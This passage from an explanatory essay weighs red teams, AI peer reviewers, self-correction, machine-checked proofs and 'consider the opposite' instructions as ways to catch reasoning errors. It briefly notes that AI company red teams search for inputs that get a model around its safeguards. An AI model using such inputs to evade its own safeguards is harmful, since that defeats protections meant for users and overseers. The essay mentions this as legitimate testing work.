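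A defender of red teams could reply that the team's job was to test for bias, not to supply another estimate. Some officials suspected that the CIA team leader had interpreted the evidence too optimistically, to fit an existing belief. If the red team's objections were sound, the other advisers should have lowered their own estimates. If they had already done so, averaging in the red team's 40% would count the same doubts twice. Friedman and Zeckhauser accept that red teams are useful for challenging other estimates and will sometimes be closer to the truth.

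Bin Laden was in the compound when US forces raided it that May. This doesn't show that 95% was the best estimate, because events with a 40% chance happen two times in five. We also can't tell whether the red team improved the decision, since Obama ordered the raid anyway and nobody knows what the advisers would have concluded without the red team. Much of the evidence for red teams consists of stories like this, and controlled comparisons seem to be scarce. A useful experiment would ask many groups to make the same estimates, assign red teams to half the groups at random, and compare the groups' accuracy over many questions.

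Red teams at AI companies have a narrower task, which is to search for inputs that make a model behave badly, such as requests that get around its safeguards. This can reveal failures that need fixing, but it doesn't help choose between two answers to a question.

### AI reviewers

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) describes CriticGPT, an early AI critic that OpenAI built by training a version of GPT-4 to point out bugs in code, partly using programs in which contractors had planted bugs. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers but sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist. Contractors who worked with it caught about as many bugs as it did alone, with fewer false reports.

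Newer critics can review whole scientific papers. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The errors involved mathematics, numbers, citations or general consistency, and ranged from subtle, such as a number in the abstract that differed from the main text in the second decimal place, to blatant, such as percentages that added up to more than 100. The team tested twelve AI reviewers, including their own system, Skepthical, and had a panel of three other models decide which errors each review caught.

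Several systems received two prompts. One was a single sentence asking for a referee report, and the other was 978 lines of instructions on what to check. Claude Code, a coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.7, could also run programs and open files.

| Planted errors detected (%) | Astrophysics, short prompt | Astrophysics, long prompt | Machine learning, short prompt | Machine learning, long prompt |
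|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5 | 61.3 | 63.9 | 81.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7 | 53.3 | 43.9 | 72.2 |
| Claude Code | 28.8 | 61.0 | 34.4 | 73.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9 | 37.3 | 11.1 | 51.1 |

The results depended heavily on the choice of critic and on its instructions. In the astrophysics tests, Claude Code could write programs to check the papers, but it wrote none when given the short prompt. With the long prompt, it wrote 21 and caught more than twice as many errors. Companies have since released stronger models than any of these, so the detection rates are probably out of date.

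Skepthical, which combines models from three companies with separate modules for mathematics, numbers and citations, caught 70.6% of the errors in astrophysics and 76.7% in machine learning. Its clearest advantage was on astrophysics citations, where it caught 46.7% of errors and no other system caught more than 26.7%. Skepthical has to open the cited papers, whereas Claude Code could have opened them but never did. But when Zubeldia and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 a more concise version of the instructions, it caught 68.9% of the errors in astrophysics and 76.1% in machine learning, which was not significantly worse than Skepthical. This is fairly good evidence that one well-instructed critic provides most of the benefit, at least for errors a reader can locate in the text.

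Weaker critics miss most errors. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planted 145 errors in 55 conference submissions and tested two older, openly available models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large. They caught 12.1% of the errors, and 22.2% when told to cross-check claims against the results and figures. Neither model noticed any of the sentences that reversed the direction of a trend. When the models reviewed the text alone, their average scores were between 7.0 and 7.2 out of 10, both for papers that human reviewers had clearly rejected and for those they had clearly accepted. Half of the reviews written without access to the figures described them anyway.

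The 60 to 80% of errors that the best AI reviewers caught is not comparable with the 30% that Schroter and colleagues' reviewers caught, because the errors were too different. Many of Zubeldia and colleagues' errors were contradictions within a paper, while the *BMJ* reviewers had to recognise flaws in the design of medical studies. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment at a machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a planted flaw, which suggests that human reviewers miss a great deal there too.

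AI reviewers can also agree with human decisions without being good at finding errors. Like the NeurIPS experiments, *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026) measures agreement. It compared three models' reviews of 300 conference submissions with human reviews. All three models gave higher scores to accepted papers than to rejected ones, but unlike the human reviewers, none distinguished papers chosen for talks from those chosen for posters. The models complained more often about missing comparisons with other methods, and the humans about computing costs.

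Kim and colleagues ran a randomized experiment at ICML 2026, a conference with 24,661 submissions, to study what happens when reviewers may use AI. A strict policy banned language models, while a permissive one let reviewers use them to understand papers and polish their writing, but not to judge the work. Among the 16,877 papers whose authors allowed either policy, the organisers moved a random tenth to the strict one. The conference accepted 27.0% of these and 26.5% of the rest, and average scores were almost identical (3.31 and 3.32 out of 6). Reviews under the permissive policy were about 7% longer. The area chairs, who oversee reviewers, rated these reviews slightly higher, but half of that difference disappeared after adjusting for length.

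In an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5% of reviewers under the strict policy reported using a language model despite the ban, and 36.5% of those under the permissive policy reported a use that it prohibited. The experiment therefore compared more AI use with less, rather than with none. It also had no planted errors, so it can't show whether AI helped reviewers find faults.

### The price of false objections

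A critic can do harm by objecting to a right answer. Let p be the share of answers that are right at first. Suppose the critic catches a share d of the wrong answers, and the solver then repairs a share r of those. The critic also objects to a share f of the right answers, and the solver then abandons a share a of those for something wrong. The change in accuracy is

(1 − p) × d × r − p × f × a.

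Suppose a critic objects to 60% of a solver's wrong answers and 10% of its right ones, and half of these objections make the solver switch from wrong to right or from right to wrong. If 65% of the answers were right at first, accuracy rises to about 72%. If 90% were right, it falls to 88.5%, because the critic then objects to more right answers than wrong ones. This critic lowers accuracy whenever the solver's first answers are right more than about 86% of the time. A critic that helps a weak model may therefore hurt a strong one, unless the solver or a judge can tell which objections are sound.

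Zubeldia and colleagues measured false objections by running the AI reviewers on the original papers, without planted errors. In astrophysics, fewer than 9% of each system's objections were clearly false, apart from two small models that performed badly throughout. In machine learning, the rate was below 10% for most systems but between 11.5 and 22.7% for the three single models with the long prompt. With the short prompt, GPT-5.5 made 131 objections to the 15 machine-learning papers, and 12 were false, which is only 9% of its objections but an average of nearly one per paper.

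Objections to the mathematics were by far the least reliable. Among the stronger systems, 30% of these objections were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of general objections. However, Zubeldia and colleagues judged them using Skepthical's own mathematics module. This may have favoured Skepthical, whose overall rates of false objections were only 2.8% and 4.0%. They also left out tentative objections and those open to interpretation, though authors have to answer those too.

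An objection can also be correct but too minor to be worth raising. In *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix*, Ghosh, Saim and Jiang (2026) asked four recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, to review papers with long appendices, where authors put supporting detail. For one set of 200 papers, 62% of the models' criticisms drew at least partly on the appendix, compared with 8.4% of human reviewers' criticisms at the same conference's 2021 to 2024 editions. This may be partly because the models' papers had to have longer appendices, and an error in an appendix can be important. But Ghosh and colleagues found that the models mostly raised small statistical points or asked for more experiments, and seldom questioned a paper's central idea.

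Human reviews have started to show the same pattern. The share of criticisms involving the appendix rose from 6.1% in 2024 to 11.3% in 2025 and 27.6% in 2026. The most likely explanation is that reviewers are passing on criticisms generated by the models they use. If several reviewers of a paper consult the same model, the editor may have fewer independent critics than reviewers.

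## The case for better first answers and outside tests

Votes, debates and critics all rely on judgments of an answer, and whoever judges it may make the same mistake as the solver. Sceptics of these methods would instead train solvers to get more answers right at the first attempt, and would check the answers with tests that don't depend on judgment, such as running a program or using a proof checker.

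### How training improves the first answer

Kang and colleagues, who found that reasoning models seldom correct a wrong first candidate answer, also studied why training on long solutions full of rechecking improves models. They collected correct solutions in which the right answer appeared more than six times, then made six training sets by cutting each solution short after its first candidate answer, its second, and so on up to the sixth. Each set contained 28 million tokens. Because solutions with more candidates were longer, the one-candidate set covered 6,754 problems and the six-candidate set covered 3,405. They trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, on each set.

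On average, the models trained on six candidates scored 4.05 percentage points higher than those trained on one. Better first answers added 3.75 points and later correction only 0.3, even though the six-candidate models wrote 5,636 more tokens of rechecking per problem. Kang and colleagues suggest that the longer examples exposed the models to several ways of approaching each problem. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct final answers, had a similar effect. In two models they compared before and after this training, better first answers added 7.7 and 4.6 points, and rechecking added 0.1 and 0.3.

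Training on more examples of successful correction did not consistently make the models better at correcting wrong answers. Most of the rechecking in these examples confirmed an answer that was already right, so the models may have had little chance to learn how to correct a wrong one. To test this, Kang and colleagues built five more training sets, with the share of examples containing a successful correction ranging from none to all. After a wrong candidate, Llama's next candidate was right 5 to 6% of the time whichever set it had trained on, and Qwen's was right about 4 to 5% of the time.

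Rechecking still has some value when a model is answering. Stopping Qwen3-8B at its first candidate answer cut its token use by 30% but lowered its accuracy by 3.8 points.

### Rechecking without new information

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked models to answer a question, review the answer for problems and then answer again, without giving them any new information. GPT-4's accuracy on a sample of school mathematics problems from GSM8K fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy on a set of multiple-choice commonsense questions fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round, probably because the wrong options looked plausible and being asked to review its answer encouraged it to switch.

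When the researchers used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising, GPT-4's score on the mathematics problems rose to 97.5%. The score could hardly have fallen, because this rule prevented the model from revising a correct answer. The models couldn't identify the better answers they were able to produce.

Huang and colleagues also found that some apparent successes of self-correction came from poor original prompts. On a writing task with set requirements, revision raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1, but the request for feedback had explained the task more fully than the original prompt. With a better original prompt, the first answer scored 81.8, and revision lowered the score to 75.1.

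Newer models have a more mixed record. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) tested 29 openly available models. Revision lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on yes-or-no reading questions, but for only 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on a test of causal reasoning. As with an outside critic, a model that is usually right at first has more right answers to spoil than wrong ones to repair. Phi-4-reasoning-plus, for example, started with 1,220 right answers out of 1,319 on GSM8K. It repaired 27 of its 99 wrong answers (27%) and spoiled 31 of the right ones (2.5%), so it ended up four answers worse off. A token limit had cut off about half of its first attempts, so it might do better with a higher limit. Llama-3.1-8B had the largest gain on GSM8K, from 17.4% to 43.0%. But 17.4% is a very low score on school mathematics, and much of the gain may again reflect a badly set up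 first attempt.

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, found larger and more consistent gains in newer models, including some from Anthropic and Google. The gains were greatest on SAT problems, where the task is to set true-or-false variables so that they meet every listed condition. Claude Haiku 4.5's score rose from 75.6% to 93.6% and Gemini 3 Pro Preview's from 97% to 100%. But on Humanity's Last Exam, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed wrong answers to right ones on 10.6% of the questions and right answers to wrong ones on 9.3%, for a net gain of about one percentage point.

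The title of Huang and colleagues' paper is therefore too strong for current models. But SAT is unusual because a model can check its answer by substituting it into each condition. Revision seems to work best when the model can test its answer instead of forming a second opinion about it.

### What a reliable checker changes

A checker that accepts every right answer and rejects every wrong one makes the selection rate 100%, so final accuracy equals coverage. In the first section's example, this checker would raise accuracy from 63% to 90%. On the other 10% of questions it would reject every candidate, which would show that the solver had not found a right answer.

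With a reliable checker, each further independent attempt raises the chance of success, as long as it has some chance of being right. Suppose a model solves a hard problem in 5% of its attempts and gives one particular wrong answer in 30%. A vote over many attempts will almost certainly return a wrong answer. With the checker, the chance of success after k independent attempts is 1 − 0.95ᵏ, which is 40% for ten attempts and 99.4% for a hundred. Even if the model succeeds only once in a thousand attempts, 5,000 attempts give it a 99.3% chance.

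### The machine-checked mathematics of 2026

Mathematics has a nearly perfect checker. In Lean, a programming language for writing formal proofs, a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the ones before. Several major results of 2026 came from AI systems that ran long searches and had their final proofs checked in Lean.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes one of these searches. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem was whether a flow that starts smoothly can develop infinite speeds. OpenAI told some groups of AI agents to prove that it can't and others to prove that it can, so no group's first guess could set the direction for all of them. Agents also worked on easier problems, and nearly 100 of them spent about 50 hours settling a similar question for the Euler equations, which leave out the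 fluid's viscosity. OpenAI then moved agents over from other problems, gave them the Euler solution, and used its coding tool Codex to pass useful ideas between groups. A group of about 10,000 agents found a proof that infinite speeds can develop, 88 hours after the first agents started. Writing the proof in Lean and checking it took another 17 hours.

Those agents exchanged 2.7 million messages on the problem, too many for anyone to review in full. Quanta Magazine reported that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result. However, the agents were not making independent attempts, and Lean checked a finished proof. OpenAI doesn't say how many earlier proofs failed or what exposed their faults. The case shows that a good test can make an answer trustworthy however it was produced, but not how much of the search depended on the test.

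Anthropic gives more detail about filtering in its account of an attempt to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which was then unsolved. The hypothesis is that all the relevant zeros of the zeta function, which determine how the prime numbers are distributed, lie on one line. A research version of Claude first tried 650 ideas, none of which worked. A staff member told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself. The copies ran thousands of numerical checks against known zeros and reviewed each other's work. They didn't prove the hypothesis, but they did prove that at least 67.2% of the zeros lie on the line, up from 41.6%. Other copies then looked for counterexamples, searched 54 papers for earlier versions of the result, and proved it again from scratch. Two of Anthropic's mathematicians studied the proof while Claude and another colleague wrote it in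 Lean. The process used opinions as well as tests, with easy numerical checks during the search and the most demanding test near the end.

Some results took less effort. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core of its algorithm with 14 million tokens of output and no human input. 3-SAT is the version of SAT in which each condition involves three variables. Trying every setting of n variables takes 2ⁿ steps, and the Exponential Time Hypothesis states that any algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c > 0. The exponent in the new algorithm's running time grows more slowly than n, which refutes the hypothesis. OpenAI's model independently found a similar algorithm.

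### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the statement in the file, but not that the statement is the one somebody wanted to prove. The lecture notes *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* give an example. The intended claim is that every prime greater than 2 is odd, but the formal version is that if p is prime and p equals 4, then p is odd. Lean accepts a proof of this because 4 isn't prime, so the conditions can never hold and any conclusion follows from them.

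The 3-SAT proofs show that careful work can make this gap much smaller. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that "no machine checks that this file says what the paper says". AI models made that comparison, and Anthropic kept the formal statement short so that people could read it too. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) points out that OpenAI's Lean proof gives a slightly weaker bound on running time than its paper, but one still strong enough to refute the hypothesis. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, read the formal statement and found that it correctly expresses the intended result. Lean leaves people with a much easier job, because a reader who can't follow a long proof may still be able to check one page of definitions.

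Even a faithful statement may not answer the question people care about. Szeider calculated that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility unless the problem has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. The theorem answers the theoretical question but doesn't help an engineer with a scheduling problem. Similarly, OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof applies a smooth outside force to the fluid. The official problem allows this, but according to Scientific American, most experts leave the force out of the equations because they assumed it made no difference. The proof settles the prize question as worded, but not the version most experts had in mind.

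### Incomplete and missing tests

Outside mathematics, most tests let some wrong answers through. A sorting program may pass three tests and still fail on a list with repeated entries. *Claudes Cycles Final Version* (2026) describes a Donald Knuth puzzle about routes through a grid, in which only 996 of the solutions for the smallest case extend to every odd size. The others pass a test on the smallest case but fail as general answers.

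Small error rates matter more as problems get harder. Suppose a system keeps trying until an answer passes, a share p of its attempts are right, and the test accepts every right answer but also a share f of the wrong ones. The chance that the accepted answer is right is

p / (p + (1 − p) × f).

If a test accepts 1% of wrong answers, the answer it accepts is right 84% of the time when 5% of attempts succeed, but only 9% of the time when 0.1% do. Further attempts don't improve these odds. A long search for a rare solution therefore needs a test as strict as Lean, and a test suite that works well for routine programming could be almost useless for it.

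Strict tests can also take a lot of work to build. Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026) gives the example of showing that a computer can combine some strings of bits in polynomial time. This is so obvious that a proof on paper wouldn't mention it, but proving it in Lean is very complicated.

For many questions, the test comes too late or doesn't exist. The conclusive test of whether bin Laden was in Abbottabad was the raid itself, but officials needed the estimates to decide whether to launch it. No program can establish whether a memo has the right tone. Sceptics of debate and criticism can reply that such questions often contain smaller ones that can be tested, such as whether the dates in the memo match the server logs. The rest still requires judgment, and the sceptics have no substitute for debate and criticism there.

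### When the question itself is wrong

A test can't expose a misreading if it is based on the same misreading. Suppose the assistant in the memo example checks its draft for strategic framing, an optimistic tone and a length of under two pages. A good board memo will pass whether the user meant a board meeting or an engineering postmortem. The likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is therefore 1, so passing is no evidence about which reading is right. Even with ten thousand attempts and a perfect checker, the assistant would still produce an excellent board memo if the user meant a postmortem.

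To catch the error, the assistant needs information that doesn't depend on its reading, such as the draft's minute-by-minute timeline or a set of requirements written by the user. OpenAI could cover the possible readings of the Navier–Stokes problem because the official wording listed four versions, but everyday requests don't come with such a list. If the wording and context fit two readings equally well, only the user knows which is right, so asking is the only outside test available.

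The best time to ask for clarification is before writing anything, since Lin and colleagues found that models did better when they had the clarified request from the start. But the assistant has to notice the ambiguity first, and it won't notice that "tomorrow's review" is ambiguous if it never considers that the review could be a postmortem.

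## Does being told to consider alternatives help?

The easiest remedy for first-answer errors is to tell the reasoner to look for an alternative by assuming the answer is wrong, arguing the other side, or keeping several readings open. This requires no second reasoner or outside test. Many people doubt that it works because it adds no information. The same person or model produces the alternatives from the same evidence, and weak ones may only make the first answer look stronger. These skeptics think a reasoner who has settled on an answer will change it only in response to new evidence or somebody who really disagrees.

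### People working alone

Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, ran two experiments with 150 participants. In the first, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two studies, one concluding that it deters murder and one that it doesn't. People in this position usually find fault with the study they dislike and come away more convinced of their original view. The researchers asked one group to be as objective and unbiased as possible. They asked another to consider, at each step, whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had reached the opposite result. The first instruction did little, but the second largely removed the bias. In the second experiment, participants chose questions to test an impression of someone's personality, and materials that drew attention to the opposite personality made their choices less one-sided.

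A request to be fair probably fails because biased people already think they are being fair. The instruction that worked gave participants a specific comparison to make. But these experiments measured bias rather than accuracy, and the first one gave participants the contrary evidence. They don't show that people can think of a good alternative when nobody supplies one.

Numerical estimates allow a stricter test because they have right answers. Vul and Pashler (2008), in *Measuring the Crowd Within*, asked 428 people eight questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States. Without warning, they then asked for a second guess, either immediately or three weeks later. The second guesses were worse than the first, but the average of the two was better than either. Averaging with an immediate second guess gave about a tenth of the benefit of averaging with another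 person's guess, and waiting three weeks raised this to about a third.

Averaging helps most when the two guesses fall on opposite sides of the truth. Suppose the right answer is 30%. Guesses of 20% and 36% average 28%, which is off by two points. Guesses of 20% and 26% average 23%, which is off by seven, halfway between their errors of ten and four. Averaging is, on average, never worse than picking one of the two guesses at random, but it gains nothing if both contain the same mistake. A delay between the guesses seems to help because people forget some of the reasoning behind their first one.

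Herzog and Hertwig (2009) tried to get the same benefit from an instruction. In *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, 101 people estimated the dates of 40 historical events twice. Half received no special instructions for the second estimate. The others were told to assume that their first estimate was wrong, think of reasons why, decide whether it was too early or too late, and then estimate again. Averaging the two estimates reduced the typical error by about 4% with these instructions and by almost nothing without them. The gain with instructions was roughly half of what people would have got by averaging their estimate with another participant's.

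White and Antonakis (2013) reanalysed the data and disputed the result. Participants without the special instructions had often given the same date twice, and averaging two identical dates gains nothing. On measures that didn't depend on how often this happened, the two groups improved equally. A defender can reply that the instruction is meant to stop people from repeating themselves. Either way, the benefit is small, and people get it only if they average their estimates. In Vul and Pashler's experiment, replacing the first guess with the second would have reduced accuracy on average.

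Asking for more counterarguments can also backfire. Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002), in *When Debiasing Backfires*, had participants read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, told them how it ended, and asked them to list either two or ten ways it could have ended differently. Participants asked for ten found the task hard and came to see the actual outcome as more inevitable. They apparently took the difficulty as evidence that there were few real alternatives. Kadous, Krische and Sedor (2006) found something similar in forecasts of company earnings. Asking for a few reasons why a company's plans might fail reduced optimism, but asking for many did not.

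### Intelligence analysts

Intelligence agencies teach a more elaborate form of the instruction, Heuer's Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, in which analysts fill in a matrix of hypotheses and evidence. Dhami and colleagues tested it on fifty British analysts. A randomly chosen half took a half-day course in the method and then had to use it on a test problem, while the rest took the course after the experiment. The problem was to judge which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. The analysts knew each tribe's share of the population (5, 20, 30 and 45%) and how common each of twelve traits was in each tribe. If the traits are treated as independent, Bayes' rule gives the tribes probabilities of 8, 15, 46 and 31%, so the third is the best answer.

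Nine of the 25 analysts using the method chose the third tribe, compared with eight of the 24 others who gave an answer. The method has no step for considering the population shares, and it seems to have distracted analysts from them. Three of the 25 analysts using the method used the shares, compared with 13 of the 25 without it.

A defender of Heuer could object that the trained analysts didn't fully follow his method. Only five of the 25 relied solely on evidence against the hypotheses, as their training required, and nine reached a conclusion that didn't match their own matrix. The trial therefore tests the method as analysts use it after half a day's training. Also, 16 of the untrained analysts drew a matrix without being asked, which would have narrowed any difference between the groups.

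The analysts also gave a probability for each tribe, so we can compare the method with simple arithmetic on their answers. The table gives the average distance from the Bayesian probabilities, on a scale from 0 to 1. It also includes two strategies that ignore the man's traits.

| Source of the four probabilities | Average error |
|---|---|
| Analysts using the method | 0.26 |
| Analysts using no set method | 0.21 |
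| All analysts, after rescaling their probabilities to add up to 1 | 0.15 |
| Average of all fifty analysts, after rescaling | 0.09 |
| 25% for every tribe | 0.135 |
| Each tribe's share of the population | 0.095 |

The difference between the first two rows could easily be chance. Each group's probabilities should have added up to 1, but they added up to 1.77 on average with the method and 1.54 without it. Before rescaling, the error for all fifty analysts was 0.23. Rescaling cut it by 35%, and averaging the rescaled judgments brought the total reduction to 61%.

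Some of this improvement doesn't depend on the analysts' insight. Averaging pulls extreme numbers towards the middle, and on this problem the middle was fairly close to the truth. An analyst who gave every tribe 25% would have beaten most colleagues, and one who repeated the population shares would have done about as well as the average of all fifty, though with the wrong tribe in first place. Still, averages over larger groups also ranked the tribes more accurately, which doesn't happen with random numbers, so averaging extracted some real information from the analysts' judgments that the matrix didn't.

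The method did have one of the effects Heuer wanted. Analysts who used it were much better at rating how useful each trait was for telling the tribes apart. Their ratings correlated at 0.68 with a mathematical measure of usefulness, compared with 0.17 in the other group. But the analysts who rated the traits best weren't noticeably more accurate about the tribes. They had learned to recognise diagnostic evidence but not to combine it, much like the participants in the CIA-sponsored experiments on Bayes' rule.

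Later tests have given the method little support. *Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis* (Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin, 2020) compared it with a procedure based on Bayes' rule. Neither improved accuracy, while rescaling and averaging participants' judgments again produced large gains. Karvetski and Mandel add that participants in this experiment made judgments before and after using the matrix, and that averages of the earlier judgments were more accurate. The difference grew as more people's judgments were averaged, which suggests that the method made their errors more alike.

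Karvetski and Mandel also ran their own experiment with less precise evidence, because the exact percentages in earlier tests might have put the method at a disadvantage. They asked 227 Canadian graduates to judge whether a gang member or a street artist was responsible for each of six cases of graffiti, based on a background check and two informants of varying reliability. The method didn't make their judgments more consistent. The cases had no correct answers, so the experiment couldn't measure accuracy.

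Two other experiments looked more directly at attachment to an early hypothesis. Whitesmith (2019), whom Karvetski and Mandel cite, found that the method did not reduce confirmation bias or the influence of the order in which evidence arrived. According to Dhami and colleagues, Lehner and colleagues (2008) found that the method reduced bias among people with no experience of analysis but not among those with experience, partly because the experienced group was less biased to begin with. However, that experiment had only 24 participants, and those using the method were no more ready to switch hypotheses.

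### Assigned and sincere dissent

In a group, one member can act as devil's advocate and argue against the favoured plan, whatever they really think. Schwenk (1990) combined the results of laboratory experiments that compared devil's advocacy with following an expert's single recommendation and with dialectical inquiry, in which a second plan built on opposite assumptions competes with the first. Devil's advocacy led to better decisions than the expert's recommendation alone, while the evidence for dialectical inquiry was less clear. This fits the view that a critic can be useful without offering a rival answer. However, participants in many of these experiments read a prepared critique with specific objections, which gave them new arguments that they wouldn't have had if they had only been told to be critical.

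Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, compared groups that included a member who sincerely held a minority opinion with groups that included a devil's advocate. The groups with a devil's advocate either didn't know the advocate's real opinion, knew that it matched the assigned position, or knew that it was the opposite. Sincere dissent led members to think of more and better solutions than any of the three kinds of devil's advocate did. In a related experiment, Nemeth and colleagues found that a devil's advocate prompted people to think of further arguments for their original view. Group members may discount an objection when they know that someone was assigned to make it. But both experiments counted and rated people's thoughts, and didn't test whether the groups reached correct answers.

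Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) compared real disagreement with devil's advocacy in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, using 201 employees and managers in groups of three. In some groups, all three members had individually preferred the same option, while in others one disagreed with the other two. Half the groups of each kind used devil's advocacy. The researchers recorded whether the groups asked for further information that supported their preference or challenged it. Real disagreement reduced the bias towards supporting information more than devil's advocacy did. One reason may be that a divided group has no single favourite to protect, and an instruction cannot create that division in a group that already agrees.

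### Language models that keep several readings open

Telling a language model to consider alternatives can help one model and hurt a closely related one. Lin and colleagues varied how many interpretations a model had to maintain in dialogues that begin with an ambiguous request and clarify it later. Gemini 2.5 Pro's success rate rose from 4.7% with one interpretation to 10.7% with three and 19.1% with five. Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 22.6% with one to 5.8% with three and 5.0% with five.

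Even the improved score is low. In another of Lin and colleagues' comparisons, the models succeeded on 43.2% of tasks when they had only the conversation to work from. If the tasks were of similar difficulty, every version of the instruction greatly reduced the success rate. The answers also kept far more residue of the interpretation the user had ruled out, scoring 1.03 on average compared with 0.18 for the plain conversation. Lin and colleagues think that listing interpretations preserves the wrong ones unless the model also has a way to remove them. If a model writes "perhaps this is for the board", that sentence stays in its context for the rest of the task.

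Their other interventions dealt with the unwanted interpretation more directly. The instruction to discard earlier assumptions and rebuild raised success from 17.5% to 27.5% and eliminated the measured residue. If each condition had 40 tasks, that is 7 successes versus 11, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In a second experiment, a model not told to ask questions asked a clarifying one 15% of the time and committed to a wrong interpretation 42.5% of the time. When told to ask if uncertain, it always asked and never committed to a wrong interpretation.

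A third experiment compared four policies, apparently on only about ten tasks each:

| Policy | Committed to a wrong interpretation (%) | Residue score |
|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 40.0 | 1.20 |
| List assumptions, then answer | 27.3 | 0.82 |
| Ask first | 0 | 0.40 |
| Ask first, then write the answer afresh | 0 | 0 |

Asking works because the user supplies information the model doesn't have, so these results are as much evidence that new information helps as that telling a model to doubt its answer helps. Because every task was ambiguous by design, the experiments couldn't measure the downside of needless questions, which is that an assistant that always asks would be tiresome to someone whose request was clear.

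### Analysts' techniques and a simulated panel of doctors

In *Before the Action*, Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 988 cases, which they built by removing the conclusions from documents such as scientific papers, company filings and accident reports. They asked each model to propose hypotheses worth investigating, once directly and once with a library of 12 analysts' techniques to choose from, including Analysis of Competing Hypotheses and structured brainstorming. Another model compared the proposals in pairs, and the researchers turned its verdicts into ratings like those used in chess.

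The techniques made almost no difference on average. Nine models gained and six lost, with changes ranging from a gain of 88 points for Kimi K2.5 to a loss of 58 for Claude Opus 4.6, compared with a gap of about 340 points between the best and worst of all the entries. The effect varied by field, however. In biomedicine, machine learning and social science, where each case called for a single main hypothesis, the techniques lowered ratings by an average of 25 points and hurt 12 of the 15 models. In finance, computer failures and accident investigation, where models could submit as many hypotheses as they liked, the techniques raised ratings by an average of 25 points and helped 11 models. Methods for generating and comparing rivals seem to be more useful when the task is to produce a set of rivals. But the ratings come from the judging model's assessment of the hypotheses and don't measure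 whether they were true.

Microsoft's diagnostic system MAI-DxO has one language model play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of likely diagnoses and updates it after each finding. A second chooses tests that would distinguish between those diagnoses. A third, the challenger, looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis and proposes tests that could disprove it. A fourth watches the cost, and a fifth checks for mistakes. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori et al., 2025) tested the system on difficult published cases with known diagnoses. In each case, the doctor or model starts with a short description and has to ask questions or order tests to learn more.

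The panel, using OpenAI's o3, diagnosed about 80% of cases correctly, compared with about 20% for a group of experienced physicians. Little of that gap can be credited to the panel, because o3 working alone got 78.6%. The panel scored 79.9% when it considered costs and 81.9% without a budget. Its larger advantage over o3 alone was ordering fewer expensive tests, spending about $2,400 per case instead of $7,850. The highest reported accuracy, 85.5%, came from combining several panels, which adds the benefit of multiple answers.

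Weaker models gained more from the panel, and the average improvement across models was about 11 percentage points. This is the best evidence here that an instructed procedure can improve accuracy, but we can't tell how much the challenger contributed, because the comparison adds all five roles at once. Besides raising doubts, the panel obtained new evidence by choosing tests that would separate the leading diagnoses, as Platt recommended.

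### When the instruction helped

Instructions worked better when they named something specific to do. Lord and colleagues' participants could imagine a study with the opposite result, but had no obvious way to become less biased. In another example, *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts*, Mandel (2015) taught 43 analysts to lay out probability problems as a tree of cases. For example, they might start with 100 suspects, divide them into guilty and innocent, and count how many in each group would fail a test. Before the lesson, 53% of the analysts consistently chose the option to which they had given the higher probability, and afterwards 83% did. Their probabilities also agreed better with Bayes' rule. Mandel compared the same analysts before and after, so practice may explain part of the gain, but the result was much better than the matrix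 produced. The tree shows people how to combine evidence, the step where Dhami and colleagues' analysts failed.

The benefit also depended on how the alternative was used. A second estimate helped when people averaged it with the first, and a clarified request helped most when the model wrote a new answer from it. A reasoner that only lists alternatives can easily lose them. Zhong and colleagues read the models' working and found cases where a model identified several plausible explanations but left most of them out of its final submission.

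It is less clear who benefits. Inexperienced analysts and weaker diagnostic models had more room to improve and gained more. But Zhong and colleagues found almost no relationship between a model's initial rating and the effect of the techniques (a rank correlation of −0.10), and Lin and colleagues' two models responded in opposite ways. Anyone adding such an instruction to an AI system should therefore compare the same model with and without it on the intended kind of task.

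The largest and most reliable improvements came when the reasoner could get outside information by asking the user, ordering a test or averaging answers with other people. An instruction can prompt a reasoner to do this.

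## How independent are the alternatives?

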